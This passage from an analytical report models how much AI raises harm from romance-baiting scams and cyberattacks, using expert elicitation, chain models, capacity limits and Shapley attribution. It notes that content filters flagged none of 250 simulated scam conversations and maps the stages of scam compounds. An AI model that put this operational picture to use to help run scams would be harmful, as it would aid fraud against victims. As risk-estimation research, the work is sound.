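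This is one reason advice can add little to a compound's takings even if AI labour adds a great deal. Compounds already have playbooks and training, so they are more likely to be limited by the time conversations take. Suppose 100 workers each hold 10 long conversations a month, and 10% of these end in a handover, for a total of 100. If a chatbot's advice improves the playbook and raises the rate to 10.5%, the compound gains five handovers a month. If AI drafts replies so that each worker can hold 20 conversations, it gains 80, even if the rate drops to 9% because the workers pay less attention. This assumes that screening supplies enough people and that the specialists can handle the additional victims.

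Safeguards also affect the two kinds of help differently. Mai and colleagues found that openly criminal questions got much less help, but the friendly messages used to build trust give a safeguard little to detect. When Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the filters correctly flagged none of them. At extraction, the request for money makes the purpose easier to recognize, which may be why some of the models in Squire's test refused or changed the terms.

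Finally, a test of advice can miss labour because of how it is scored. The top two levels of the scale for ready-to-use material were reserved for tools that carry out tasks themselves, with or without close human direction. Very few answers reached those levels, and the team considered such work beyond the models of the time. The sellers in Squire's test handled the conversation in a small scam from the buyer's first message to the payment. AI labour could therefore contribute a lot in 2026 even though advice scored low in 2025, so an estimate needs separate figures for advice and labour.

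### The evidence by stage

| Stage | Main evidence | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | Heiding and colleagues, 101 people; Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | AI equal to experts in the first trial and less than half as effective in the second | No test of wrong-number texts; the hybrid arm hardly differed from AI alone |
| Screening | None directly | AI web profiles accurate for 88% of people in the 2024 phishing trial | No comparison of whom AI and people would choose |
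| Trust-building | Gressel and colleagues, 22 people | Higher trust in the AI; 10 people complied with it and 4 with the person | No hybrid arm, practised scammers or translation; different requests |
| Extraction | Squire, 1,200 simulated sales; Yuan and colleagues, 18,648 simulated scams | Payment in 61% of sales; success in about 5% of scams | No human victims or human scammers; no investment fraud that follows weeks of trust |
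| Advice at any stage | Mai and colleagues, 20,088 evaluations | Mostly refusals or generic information | No measured web-search baseline; no criminals or victims |

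## Using expert estimates where no trial exists

No trial has tested AI at the screening stage of a scam, and the tests of the extraction stage used simulated victims. Estimates for these stages have to come from people who know the crime well. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get them. Several specialists answer the same precisely worded question, each giving a best guess, a range and their reasons, and an analyst combines the answers. The nuclear industry has long relied on this method where there are few accidents to count.

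Expert forecasts can still be badly wrong, and those made before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were far too high. A good procedure therefore records how unsure the experts are and lets someone check the forecasts later.

The most detailed example for AI misuse is the set of nine cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues built at the research organization SaferAI. An estimate for a scam would follow the same steps, though none of the models covers romance-baiting.

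### The scenario and its baseline

Each scenario combines a type of criminal, a target and a method of attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the full procedure and count 560 possible combinations. They kept nine, favouring common attacks and dropping unrealistic ones, near-duplicates, and any where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Because of that last exclusion, readers can't treat the share of the nine that show uplift as the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

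In the simplest scenario, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 gets into a company's email by phishing and changes the bank details on an invoice. In the most advanced, a state agency steals missile designs. The others are data theft with bought passwords, password theft for resale, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

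The next step is to set a baseline in which AI gives criminals no significant help. For ransomware against small firms, the team gave every factor a best guess and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value was below the range and a 5% chance that it was above.

| Factor | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
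| Average ransom, counting victims who refuse as zero | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

An attack involves other steps besides getting in. Including them lowers the chance of success to 6.4%, and the best guesses then imply about $102 million of harm a year. To check whether this was plausible, the team calculated how much each gang member would take in, which came to about $210,000 a year before costs.

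The figure of ten gangs shows how much judgement a baseline can contain. The team started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger group, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of about ten people. It then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack firms of the right size, 40% of the remainder both steal and lock files, and 29% of those get in through a flaw in a public-facing system, which leaves nine or ten gangs. Some of these shares come from industry surveys and others are guesses, and an error in any of them changes the total in proportion.

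One outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. For example, the team had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This is some evidence that reviewers catch large errors, but the test involved only one person, who knew that some values might be false. It provides little evidence about smaller errors because the changes were large. The team also acknowledges that reviewers who see a finished number may shift their own estimates towards it.

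### The indicator and the question

Experts can't say how much AI would help a gang unless they know how capable the AI is. The team therefore tied each question to an indicator, a measurable sign of capability. It looked at two dozen hacking benchmarks and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five, from easy to hard, to represent five levels of AI capability.

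The team asked experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate how likely a gang with full access to that AI is to get into the network. The experts were to consider what else such an AI could probably do, rather than whether that particular task would help.

Asking the question in this form lets the analyst reuse the estimates for later models. When a new AI solves a harder task, the analyst looks up the answer that experts already gave for that level instead of asking them again.

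### Two rounds of estimates

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine agreed to join. This is a convenience sample, and people willing to spend weeks on the study may have stronger views about AI than those who declined.

For each question, an expert gave four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lay inside the range. Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start with one number tend to stay close to it. Each expert also wrote their reasons.

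The experts first made estimates alone. They then met online, where skilled forecasters led a discussion of the experts' biggest disagreements. Afterwards each expert made a second set of estimates alone, and nobody had to agree with the group. This procedure is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

The discussion exposed disagreements that averaging the experts' estimates would have hidden. When considering the number of gangs, some experts argued that the main barrier to entry was not technical, because one ransomware group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from anyone who wanted to join. Others thought newcomers could avoid joining such a group by using old ransomware code that had become public. When considering attempts per gang, the experts agreed that AI could save a lot of technical work but disagreed about whether gangs would want the attention that more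 attacks would bring. Better hacking tests wouldn't settle either dispute, because both concern how criminals behave.

The ransomware scenario requires each expert to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI, which is 50 estimates per round. Over two rounds, each expert gives 100 estimates, or 400 numbers. The team had already reduced the work somewhat by not asking about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

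Human experts therefore gave estimates for only this scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and gave one round of estimates. A human specialist then looked through the results for implausible values.

### From answers to a distribution

The analyst turns each expert's answers into a curve that shows how likely that expert thinks each value is. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, they use a related curve called PERT. It has a lowest possible value a, a most likely value m and a highest possible value b, and its mean is

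μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

The mean therefore depends on the range as well as the best guess. If an expert thinks 10 gangs is most likely but the number could be anywhere from 1 to 60, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 60) / 6, or about 17.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a total. It repeats this many thousands of times. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves that person's view of the crime, so someone who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals. Averaging the experts' estimates first would remove those totals and make the result look more certain than it is.

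The estimated totals can vary enormously. For ransomware against small firms with the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of totals ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. That range comes from simulated experts, who disagreed less than the human experts did.

### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that criminals using the best AI of October 2025 would do more harm than at baseline. The increase was largest for the amateur phisher. The reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that existing AI could already help to write personalised emails and to collect and sort information about their recipients. This seems reasonable, and the phishing trials in the previous section show that AI can do both jobs. But no human expert estimated the size of the increase, so citing it as the judgement of cybersecurity specialists would be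 a mistake.

In the models, uplift neither rose nor fell steadily with the criminals' skill. The largest source of uplift varied between scenarios, but it was never an increase in attempts per criminal. There was no clear sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move up to larger victims, since the modelled number of gangs attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms changed little.

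The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a gang already gets in 60% of the time, even a perfect tool can multiply that rate by only 1.67, but one expert could estimate that the number of gangs will rise by a tenth and another that it will rise tenfold. For a scam, the corresponding uncertainty is in how many people the compounds contact and how much each victim loses. Extra experts may be more useful for estimating those quantities than for estimating another conversion rate.

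The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew their view was unusual. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else. They weren't necessarily wrong, because the group could be mistaken. Some experts also seemed inattentive. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

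On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in total harm, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their results are lower than human specialists would estimate. But the specialists' estimates may be too high, as human estimates were in the biology trial. The comparison shows that a language model can imitate specialists fairly well on probabilities, at least for one kind of attack, but it can't show whether the model or the specialists estimate quantities more accurately.

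### Why some scenarios show negative uplift

In two scenarios, espionage by a state agency and ransomware against large firms, the estimated harm fell when the attackers used the AI available in October 2025. The simulated experts' rationale was that these tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. AI tools can have this effect, but part of the fall comes from the estimation method itself.

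The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, even though they had seen the baseline range. A narrower range can lower the mean even when the best guess goes up. In the earlier example, a quantity was most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 60, which gave a mean of about 17. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 11 and gives a range of 5 to 20, the new mean is (5 + 44 + 20) / 6 = 11.5. The modeled mean falls by nearly a third, although the estimator expected a small increase.

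The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. In the prompt published with their method, Murray and colleagues tell the simulated expert to account for "real-world friction" and for errors that make failure more likely, so an answer that mentions friction may partly be repeating the instructions.

The published results don't separate these causes. I would treat most of the fall for espionage as an artefact, because a first-rate intelligence agency could stop using a tool that hindered it, which would bring its uplift back to about zero. The simulated experts conceded that such an agency could limit the friction. I am less sure about ransomware against large firms, where the friction they described concerned the size of the ransom. Rerunning the models with ranges as wide as the baseline's would show how much of each fall remains.

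The artefact may also affect the positive results. If narrow ranges lowered the means in the other scenarios, the simulated experts' underlying estimates of how much AI helps were higher than the models' outputs.

### The indicators measure hacking

The largest problem with applying this work to scams is that neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. Murray and colleagues name this as a limitation. Even the estimate for amateur phishing, which requires deceiving somebody, depends on how well an AI solves hacking problems.

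Negotiating payment is the one stage of the ransomware scenario that resembles a scam's extraction stage. The team linked it to Cybench because some of the benchmark's puzzles involve cryptography, and stronger encryption might give the gang more leverage. It admitted that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiation. Many of the human experts also found it hard to estimate this step's probability from the benchmark, and their estimates for it were among those that differed most. Some argued that older models which coded well usually wrote well too, but that training focused on technical problems has weakened the connection. If so, hacking scores will become less and less useful for estimating a model's ability to persuade.

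The indicators are imprecise even for hacking. The best BountyBench result the team had came from an OpenAI agent that solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The team treated this as equivalent to an AI that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of a hypothetical AI that differed from the real agent, which failed at some easy tasks and solved some very hard ones.

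The levels are also out of date. The team set the October 2025 "state of the art" at Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench and the OpenAI agent's 12.5% on BountyBench, and later models have overtaken both. It also ran each scenario with an AI that could solve every task, which generally produced higher estimates. These estimates are probably a better guide to the models of late 2026, but once models can solve a whole benchmark, it can't measure further progress, and the experts have to make new estimates using a harder one.

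A scam estimate needs indicators that involve people, or at least conversation. One candidate is the share of guarded buyers who pay in simulated sales like Squire's, if the buyers stay the same while the seller changes. Another is the trust score from a week of chat with volunteers, as in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, which is closer to the crime but too slow and expensive to repeat for each new model. A sensible compromise would be to run the simulation on every model and the volunteer experiment occasionally, to check whether the two scores still rise together.

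### Starting from the attacker's costs

Google DeepMind's method relies more on records of past attacks than on imagining future AI. Rodriguez and colleagues began with over 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and investigators' reports on breaches. They used these to choose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and flooding websites with traffic.

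For each type of attack, Murray and colleagues looked for the stages that took attackers the most time, effort and expertise. They used timelines from past breaches and asked experts to compare how much each stage required in historical cases. They counted any stage that took at least 10% of the attack's total resources as a bottleneck. The last step is to test AI on those stages and measure how much time it saves, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the work can be repeated against other targets.

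This method still depends on experts, but they have an easier question to answer. Somebody who has investigated fifty break-ins can say which part probably took longest, but would find it much harder to say how often a gang would succeed with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Defenders can also use the results directly, because they show the stages where attackers are about to save the most. From tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and do more, rather than giving them new abilities. They also found that most existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected stages such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, where AI showed considerable promise.

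The disadvantage is that the calculation estimates only cost. If a stage accounts for 40% of an attack's cost and AI halves the cost of that stage, the attack becomes 20% cheaper, but we can't infer from this how many more attacks will follow or how many will succeed. We can't get those numbers from the 12,000 records either, because they are attempts to use AI rather than attacks that worked.

Identifying bottlenecks by their share of resources can also pick out the wrong stage. In the compound division that Gressel and colleagues studied, first contact and trust-building took most of the staff and would easily count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule, while extraction employed so few people that it might not count. Yet extraction could still limit a compound that was short of good specialists, however little the earlier stages cost. The cost method is best for finding where AI saves labour,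 and expert estimates of success rates are best for finding where it changes results. Murray and colleagues also regard the two as complementary.

### Linking the estimates together

Experts' answers about different stages are often connected. If an AI writes better Spanish than they expected, the better Spanish will probably raise both the reply rate and the number of people who come to trust the scammer. A Bayesian network records such connections in a diagram. Each point stands for something uncertain, an arrow shows that one thing affects another, and each point has probabilities that depend on the points with arrows leading to it.

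In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, propose using these networks to set limits on acceptable risk. They argue that most AI companies base their limits on what a model can do, and that these limits are only weakly connected to evidence of harm. A network can combine test scores, incident reports and expert opinion, and analysts can update it as new evidence arrives. The paper uses phishing as its case study but doesn't propose a particular limit.

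A small invented example shows how the updating works. Experts think there is a 50% chance that a new model writes convincing Spanish. If it does, they expect 12% of Spanish-speaking targets to reach the handover, and if it doesn't, 4%. Their overall estimate is therefore 8%. The model then passes a language test that 90% of convincing writers pass, along with 20% of unconvincing ones. The chance that it writes convincingly rises to

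(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%,

and the expected handover rate rises to about 10.5%. If the reply rate depends on the same point in the diagram, it rises too, without another round of questions.

Murray and colleagues already use a simple Bayesian network, but they leave out many possible connections. For example, they don't allow a higher chance of success to attract more gangs, although it plausibly would. Each added connection makes the network more realistic but gives the experts more to estimate, often about combinations of circumstances that nobody has seen. A network also can't improve poor estimates, and the 12% and 4% in the example are still opinions.

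According to Jackson and colleagues, a limit in Meta's framework includes a scenario in which AI automates a romance-baiting scam from beginning to end for significantly less than the same services cost on the black market. "Significantly" could mean a tenth less or nine-tenths less. Experts could supply a number, but they would first need a question they all understood the same way.

### A protocol for one scam stage

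The same procedure can be run on a much smaller scale for a single stage of a scam. Extraction is a good choice because it ends in an event that can be counted, the first payment. The panel should include people who see different parts of the crime, such as bank fraud investigators, police, people who support victims, and former senior insiders where they can take part safely. A cybersecurity panel like the one for ransomware would know too little about scams.

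1. **The question.** "Compounds in Southeast Asia hand English-speaking victims to senior specialists once the victims have agreed to hear about an investment. Of every 100 victims handed over, how many on average will make a first payment within 30 days if the specialists have the tools they used in January 2026? How many if they can also use this named model, without safeguards, to draft every message?" The wording fixes the moment of handover, because compounds differ on it, and asks for an average so that experts don't widen their ranges to allow for one unusually good or bad compound.

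2. **The range.** Each expert gives the lowest plausible number, the highest, a best guess and their confidence in the range. They do this for both versions of the question, side by side. If the same person sets both ranges at the same time, an accidental difference in width is less likely to pass for an effect of AI. The analyst should still ask about any range that becomes much narrower when AI is added.

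3. **The reason.** Each expert writes down what the AI would change, what it would leave as it is, and what evidence would change their mind. "It writes better" is too vague. "It answers at three in the morning, when the specialist is asleep and the victim is having doubts" describes something that a trial could test. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, and everybody answers again alone.

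4. **The later check.** The analyst dates and stores the answers before any results arrive. Records seized from a compound might eventually show how many victims paid before and after it adopted a tool, but nobody can count on getting them. Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions about forthcoming uplift trials, and a scam panel could do the same. If each member predicts ten results from trials or simulations that are due within the year, and gives ranges with 80% confidence, about eight of the ten should contain the result. If only five do, the analyst should widen that expert's range for extraction as well.

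For each expert, this comes to eight numbers a round.

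## Combining the stages into one estimate

Trials and expert panels give a separate figure for each stage of a scam. Multiplying these figures to get one estimate works as long as every stage can grow. If one stage is already full, it can't take the extra people coming from earlier stages, and multiplying overstates the harm. In the hypothetical scam compound below, the same two improvements from AI raise victims' losses threefold or by only a fifth, depending on how many victims the senior specialists can handle.

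### The chain model

Suppose a compound contacts a million people a year without AI. About 5% reply and the team keeps a fifth of those, so 1% pass screening. Of these, 2.5% come to trust the persona and reach the handover, 40% of those pay, and the average payer loses $20,000. AI then doubles the number of contacts and multiplies the trust-building success rate by 1.5.

| | Baseline | With AI, by multiplication |
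|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Pass screening | 10,000 (1%) | 20,000 (1%) |
| Reach the handover | 250 (2.5%) | 750 (3.75%) |
| Pay | 100 (40%) | 300 (40%) |
| Average loss | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $2.0m | $6.0m |

The total comes from turning each count into the next one. With a vertical bar meaning "given that", the chain is

H = N × P(screened) × P(handed over | screened) × P(pays | handed over) × L.

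This is arithmetic, and it holds for any scam in which nobody skips a stage. The threefold rise (2 × 1.5) also assumes that AI changes only the number of contacts and one rate, and that the front-line workers hold twice as many conversations as before.

Murray and colleagues use the same rule for cyberattacks. In their models, one failed step ends the attack, so they ask experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did, then multiply the probabilities.

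### Why each rate depends on the stage before

Leaving the "given that" out of a question can make an estimate badly wrong. In the baseline, 100 of the 10,000 people who pass screening eventually pay, so an expert asked "What share of suitable targets pay?" might correctly answer 1%. If the analyst enters that figure as the extraction rate, the calculation counts the difficulty of winning trust twice, and 10,000 × 2.5% × 1% gives two or three payers instead of 100.

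Each rate also applies to a particular group of people, and AI can change who is in the group. A compound presumably starts with its best lists of phone numbers, so the second million people it contacts may be poorer or more suspicious than the first. Suppose only 0.5% of them pass screening, and 3% of those who pass reach the handover with AI's help, compared with 3.75% of those who pass in the first million. The first million then produces 375 handovers and the second 150. The total loss is $4.2m, or 2.1 times the baseline, even though AI has doubled the contacts and made the workers 1.5 times as effective with the original kind of target.

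Screening determines which stages' rates fall when a longer list brings in more unsuitable people. According to Gressel and colleagues, compounds drop most of these people during first contact and early trust-building, for example because they rarely reply or remain doubtful. If screeners catch all of them immediately, only the screening rate falls, but those they miss lower the rates for trust-building and perhaps extraction. A more convincing first message can have the same effect as a longer list because it attracts replies from people who will never pay, as in Cormac Herley's argument about obviously suspicious emails.

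No study has measured how quickly the rates fall as a compound reaches more people. An expert panel should therefore give separate rates for the people the compound already reaches and for those it would reach only with AI. An average for everyone would hide the difference, and a trial that recruits the same kind of volunteer for every arm can't detect it.

### When the specialists are full

Now suppose that the senior specialists can handle only 300 victims a year. Writing K for that capacity, the formula from the first section becomes

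H = min(N × c₁ × c₂ × c₃, K) × c₄ × L,

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. In the baseline, the specialists deal with 250 victims and have room for 50 more. With AI, 750 people are ready for the handover, and the result depends on what the compound does with them.

| What the compound does | Victims who pay | Average loss | Total loss | Rise over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first 300 and drops the rest | 120 | $20,000 | $2.4m | 1.2 times |
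| Takes the richest 300 | 120 | $30,000 | $3.6m | 1.8 times |
| Rushes all 750, so that only 24% pay | 180 | $20,000 | $3.6m | 1.8 times |
| Expands the specialist team to handle 750 | 300 | $20,000 | $6.0m | 3 times |

The 1.2-fold rise in the top row is 300 divided by 250. It measures the specialists' spare capacity, not how good the AI is. If AI had made trust-building ten times as successful, the total would still be $2.4m. An improvement in extraction, however, would raise the total in proportion. If half of the 300 paid, losses would reach $3.0m.

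Selecting the richest 300 people produces target uplift. A trial of trust-building would miss this uplift because it measures how many people come to trust the operator, not how much they own. The row also assumes that rich victims are as likely to pay as anyone else. If they are more careful with money, the total would be below $3.6m.

A real limit is probably softer than K. Overworked specialists could answer more slowly and lose more victims, as in the third row. That row has the same total loss as the second but 60 more victims, so the dollar total alone wouldn't show the difference.

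The expansion in the last row takes time. A compound may be unable to train specialists within a month but able to within a year, so an estimate has to specify the period it covers. The next section discusses costs, including whether the expansion would pay for itself.

AI may also raise the limit directly. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When machines take over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Software that handles routine reminders and fake account statements might help a specialist in the same way. If that work takes 60% of the specialist's day and AI halves it, the whole job takes 70% as long. The team could then handle about 430 victims instead of 300, and losses would be about $3.4m.

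Nobody has published a figure for K in real compounds. Gressel and colleagues' staffing figures don't separate specialists from managers and launderers, or show how many victims each specialist handles. Knowing K could matter more to the estimate than measuring the chatbot better.

### How much automating most of the work can achieve

Amdahl (1967) described a general limit on the gain from speeding up part of a job. He argued that computers with many processors would disappoint because some of the work has to happen one step at a time. About 40% of the instructions that computers ran at the time were housekeeping that had to be done in sequence. He estimated that even if a specialized machine could halve that share, the whole job could go only five to seven times faster.

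Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but others have since written the argument as a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1 / (1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which drafting takes 20% of the time. Making the drafting 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and the most that any drafting speedup could achieve is 1.25 times.

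In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. If their share of the staff matches their share of the work, automating all of it would multiply output per remaining worker by at most 1 / 0.13, or about 7.7. AI that doubled those workers' speed would multiply output per worker by about 1.8.

The 7.7 is a gain in output per worker, and victims' losses probably could not rise by that much. A division that replaced its front-line staff with software and changed nothing else would take the same money with about an eighth of the people. To multiply the losses by 7.7, it would have to keep everybody and move the former chat workers into extraction, management and laundering. Amdahl's law allows for this switch because it treats all work as interchangeable. But compounds reserve extraction for their most skilled operators,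 who are likely to reach their capacity long before output rises 7.7 times.

The ceiling can also be too low. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to teams of AI agents, mentions the counterargument, known as Gustafson's law, that people with more computing power tend to take on larger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If the work AI can't do stays the same size while the rest grows, the ceiling rises. Some of the 13% may be fixed in this way, since a compound that is twice as busy doesn't need a second boss. If half of it were, the ceiling for a very large operation would approach 15. Extraction is different because every additional victim takes up more of a specialist's time.

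### Weak links

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. The theory is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a skill q, the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's step, and multiplying the q's together gives the share expected to survive all the steps. With four steps at 95%, about 81% of the value survives. If one step falls to 50%, about 43% survives, and even perfect work on the other three would raise that only to 50%.

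Multiplication also makes an improvement at one stage worth more when the other stages succeed more often. In the invented compound, raising trust-building success by half adds $1.0m if 40% of the victims handed over go on to pay, but $0.5m if 20% do. A trial of trust-building alone can't provide a dollar figure, because the value of an improvement depends on how often the people who take over afterwards get victims to pay.

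Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can discard a faulty item before more effort goes into it. The most skilled people then end up in the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more value. His example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of the figure to assistants but painted the face and hands himself. In the compound, a new contact is worth an average of $2 to the gang, a person who passes screening $200 and a victim at the handover $8,000. Losing one victim at the handover therefore costs the gang as much as losing 4,000 new contacts. Insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study similarly said that extraction was reserved for senior staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

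This suggests that gangs will be slow to let AI handle extraction, but they have more reason to use it when their specialists can't take on more victims. Suppose that AI persuades only 20% of victims to pay, half the specialists' rate. Handing all 750 victims to AI would produce 150 payers and $3.0m, more than the $2.4m that the specialists can take from 300. If the specialists kept their 300 and AI took the other 450, there would be 210 payers and losses of $4.2m. In Kremer's theory, several mediocre workers can't replace one good worker on the same item, but a firm can run as many production lines as it likes. AI can therefore add harm at this stage even if it performs worse than a specialist, as long as it gets some money from victims the compound would otherwise have dropped.

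The O-ring theory is easy to confuse with a capacity limit. In Kremer's theory, a poor step reduces the value of everything, but improvements elsewhere still help. Under a strict capacity limit, improving the stages before the one at capacity adds nothing. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) allows for this second kind of weak link in its model of the American economy. In a simple version of the model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. To find out which description fits a compound, investigators could check whether victims who are ready for the handover have to wait, or whether workers abandon them.

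How much AI adds at one stage can also depend on the stages next to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work that consists of a fixed sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person can check the final result instead of every step, so the gain depends on both how many steps AI can do and whether those steps are next to each other. In the paper's data on ordinary occupations and business processes, the steps people leave to AI are next to each other far more often than would be expected by chance.

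Lure, screening and trust-building are adjacent and consist mostly of text, so they are good candidates for AI to do in a single run, without a person checking between stages. A trial of any one stage would still have a person checking before and after it. Multiplying the results of three such trials could understate the effect of AI doing the whole run, because the checks in between disappear, or overstate it if early mistakes go unnoticed and build up. Demirer and colleagues also expect gains to come in jumps, when AI becomes reliable enough to make a longer run worthwhile. A small effect from this year's model is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of the next one.

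### Ransomware and alternative routes

An intrusion often has several possible ways in, and multiplying their success rates would be wrong because the attacker needs only one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two routes works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

An attacker who tries two routes that each work 30% of the time gets in 51% of the time. If AI doubles the success rate of one route to 60%, the total rises to 72%, only 1.4 times as high. Murray and colleagues treat the case differently if trying one route rules out the other, for instance because a failed attempt would alert the victim. The attacker then picks the better route, and the chance of getting in doubles from 30% to 60%.

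A full extraction stage also protects ransomware victims less than it protects scam victims. A person the scam's specialists never contact keeps their savings, but a firm with locked files has to repair its systems even if the gang has nobody free to negotiate. In Murray and colleagues' baseline for small firms, recovery costs made up about four-fifths of the damage. So if AI increased break-ins and the negotiators couldn't keep up, most of the harm would still grow.

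Jones (2026) argues more broadly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because useful work needs every step to go well, but may speed up the risks, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link. A gang's capacity limits are a poor guide to this kind of harm, which depends on how much of the victim's business relies on the system that fails.

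### Dividing the credit

People usually want to know how much of the total came from each stage. In the uncapped example, losses rise by $4.0m, and each stage's share of that increase depends on which of the two improvements comes first.

| Order | Added by more contacts | Added by better trust-building |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts first | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Trust-building first | $3.0m | $1.0m |
| Average | $2.5m | $1.5m |

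The averages in the bottom row are the Shapley values. To calculate them, an analyst lists every order in which the causes could arrive, notes how much each cause adds on arrival, and averages those amounts for each cause. The values always add up to the total change, and two causes that contribute equally get equal credit. Four causes can arrive in 24 orders, which a computer can still handle easily.

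Murray and colleagues calculate Shapley values from the logarithm of the harm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so in a simple chain each factor adds the same amount whatever the order. Contacts get log 2 / log 3, or 63% of the credit, and trust-building gets log 1.5 / log 3, or 37%. Splitting the harm in dollars instead gives almost the same result here (62.5% to 37.5%), but the two methods can differ more when the changes are larger.

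The capacity limit changes the result. If the specialists can handle only 300 victims, either improvement alone is enough to fill their time. Whichever comes first gets credit for the whole rise, from $2.0m to $2.4m, and the other gets nothing. Averaged over both orders, the credit splits equally. Other limits give other splits, using logarithms each time:

| Specialists' capacity | Total loss | Credit to contacts | Credit to trust-building |
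|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $2.4m | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | $3.2m | 57% | 43% |
| 500 | $4.0m | 71% | 29% |
| 750 or more | $6.0m | 63% | 37% |

The AI does the same thing in all four rows, so a figure like "trust-building accounts for 37% of the uplift" depends on more than the AI. The shares also don't rise or fall steadily across the rows. At a capacity of 500, doubling the contacts is enough to fill every place, while better trust-building alone produces only 375 handovers, so contacts get more of the credit than in any other row.

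The shares also depend on which causes the analyst lists. Suppose the compound expands its specialist team from 300 to 750 places, and the analyst counts this as a third cause. Averaged over the six possible orders, contacts get 37% of the credit, trust-building 24% and the new specialists 39%. Hiring them would have added nothing without AI, because the old team wasn't full. If the compound hired them only because AI had brought in so many victims, the whole $4.0m is still harm that AI added, and the 39% means only that AI couldn't have caused all of it without the new specialists.

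The shares also don't measure how much losses would fall if someone took one improvement away. With a limit of 300, contacts get half the credit, but returning to a million contacts would not reduce losses, because better trust-building would still supply 375 people for the 300 places. Without a limit, contacts get 63% of the credit, but returning to a million would remove $3.0m of the $4.0m, or 75%. To find the effect of blocking AI at one stage, the analyst has to run the model again without AI at that stage.

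Published shares need particular care if some factors have fallen. Murray and colleagues scale their values so that the absolute values add up to 100%. If AI multiplied one factor by four and halved another, their method would give 67% and −33%. These figures compare the sizes of the two changes, so 67% is not the growing factor's share of the net rise.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

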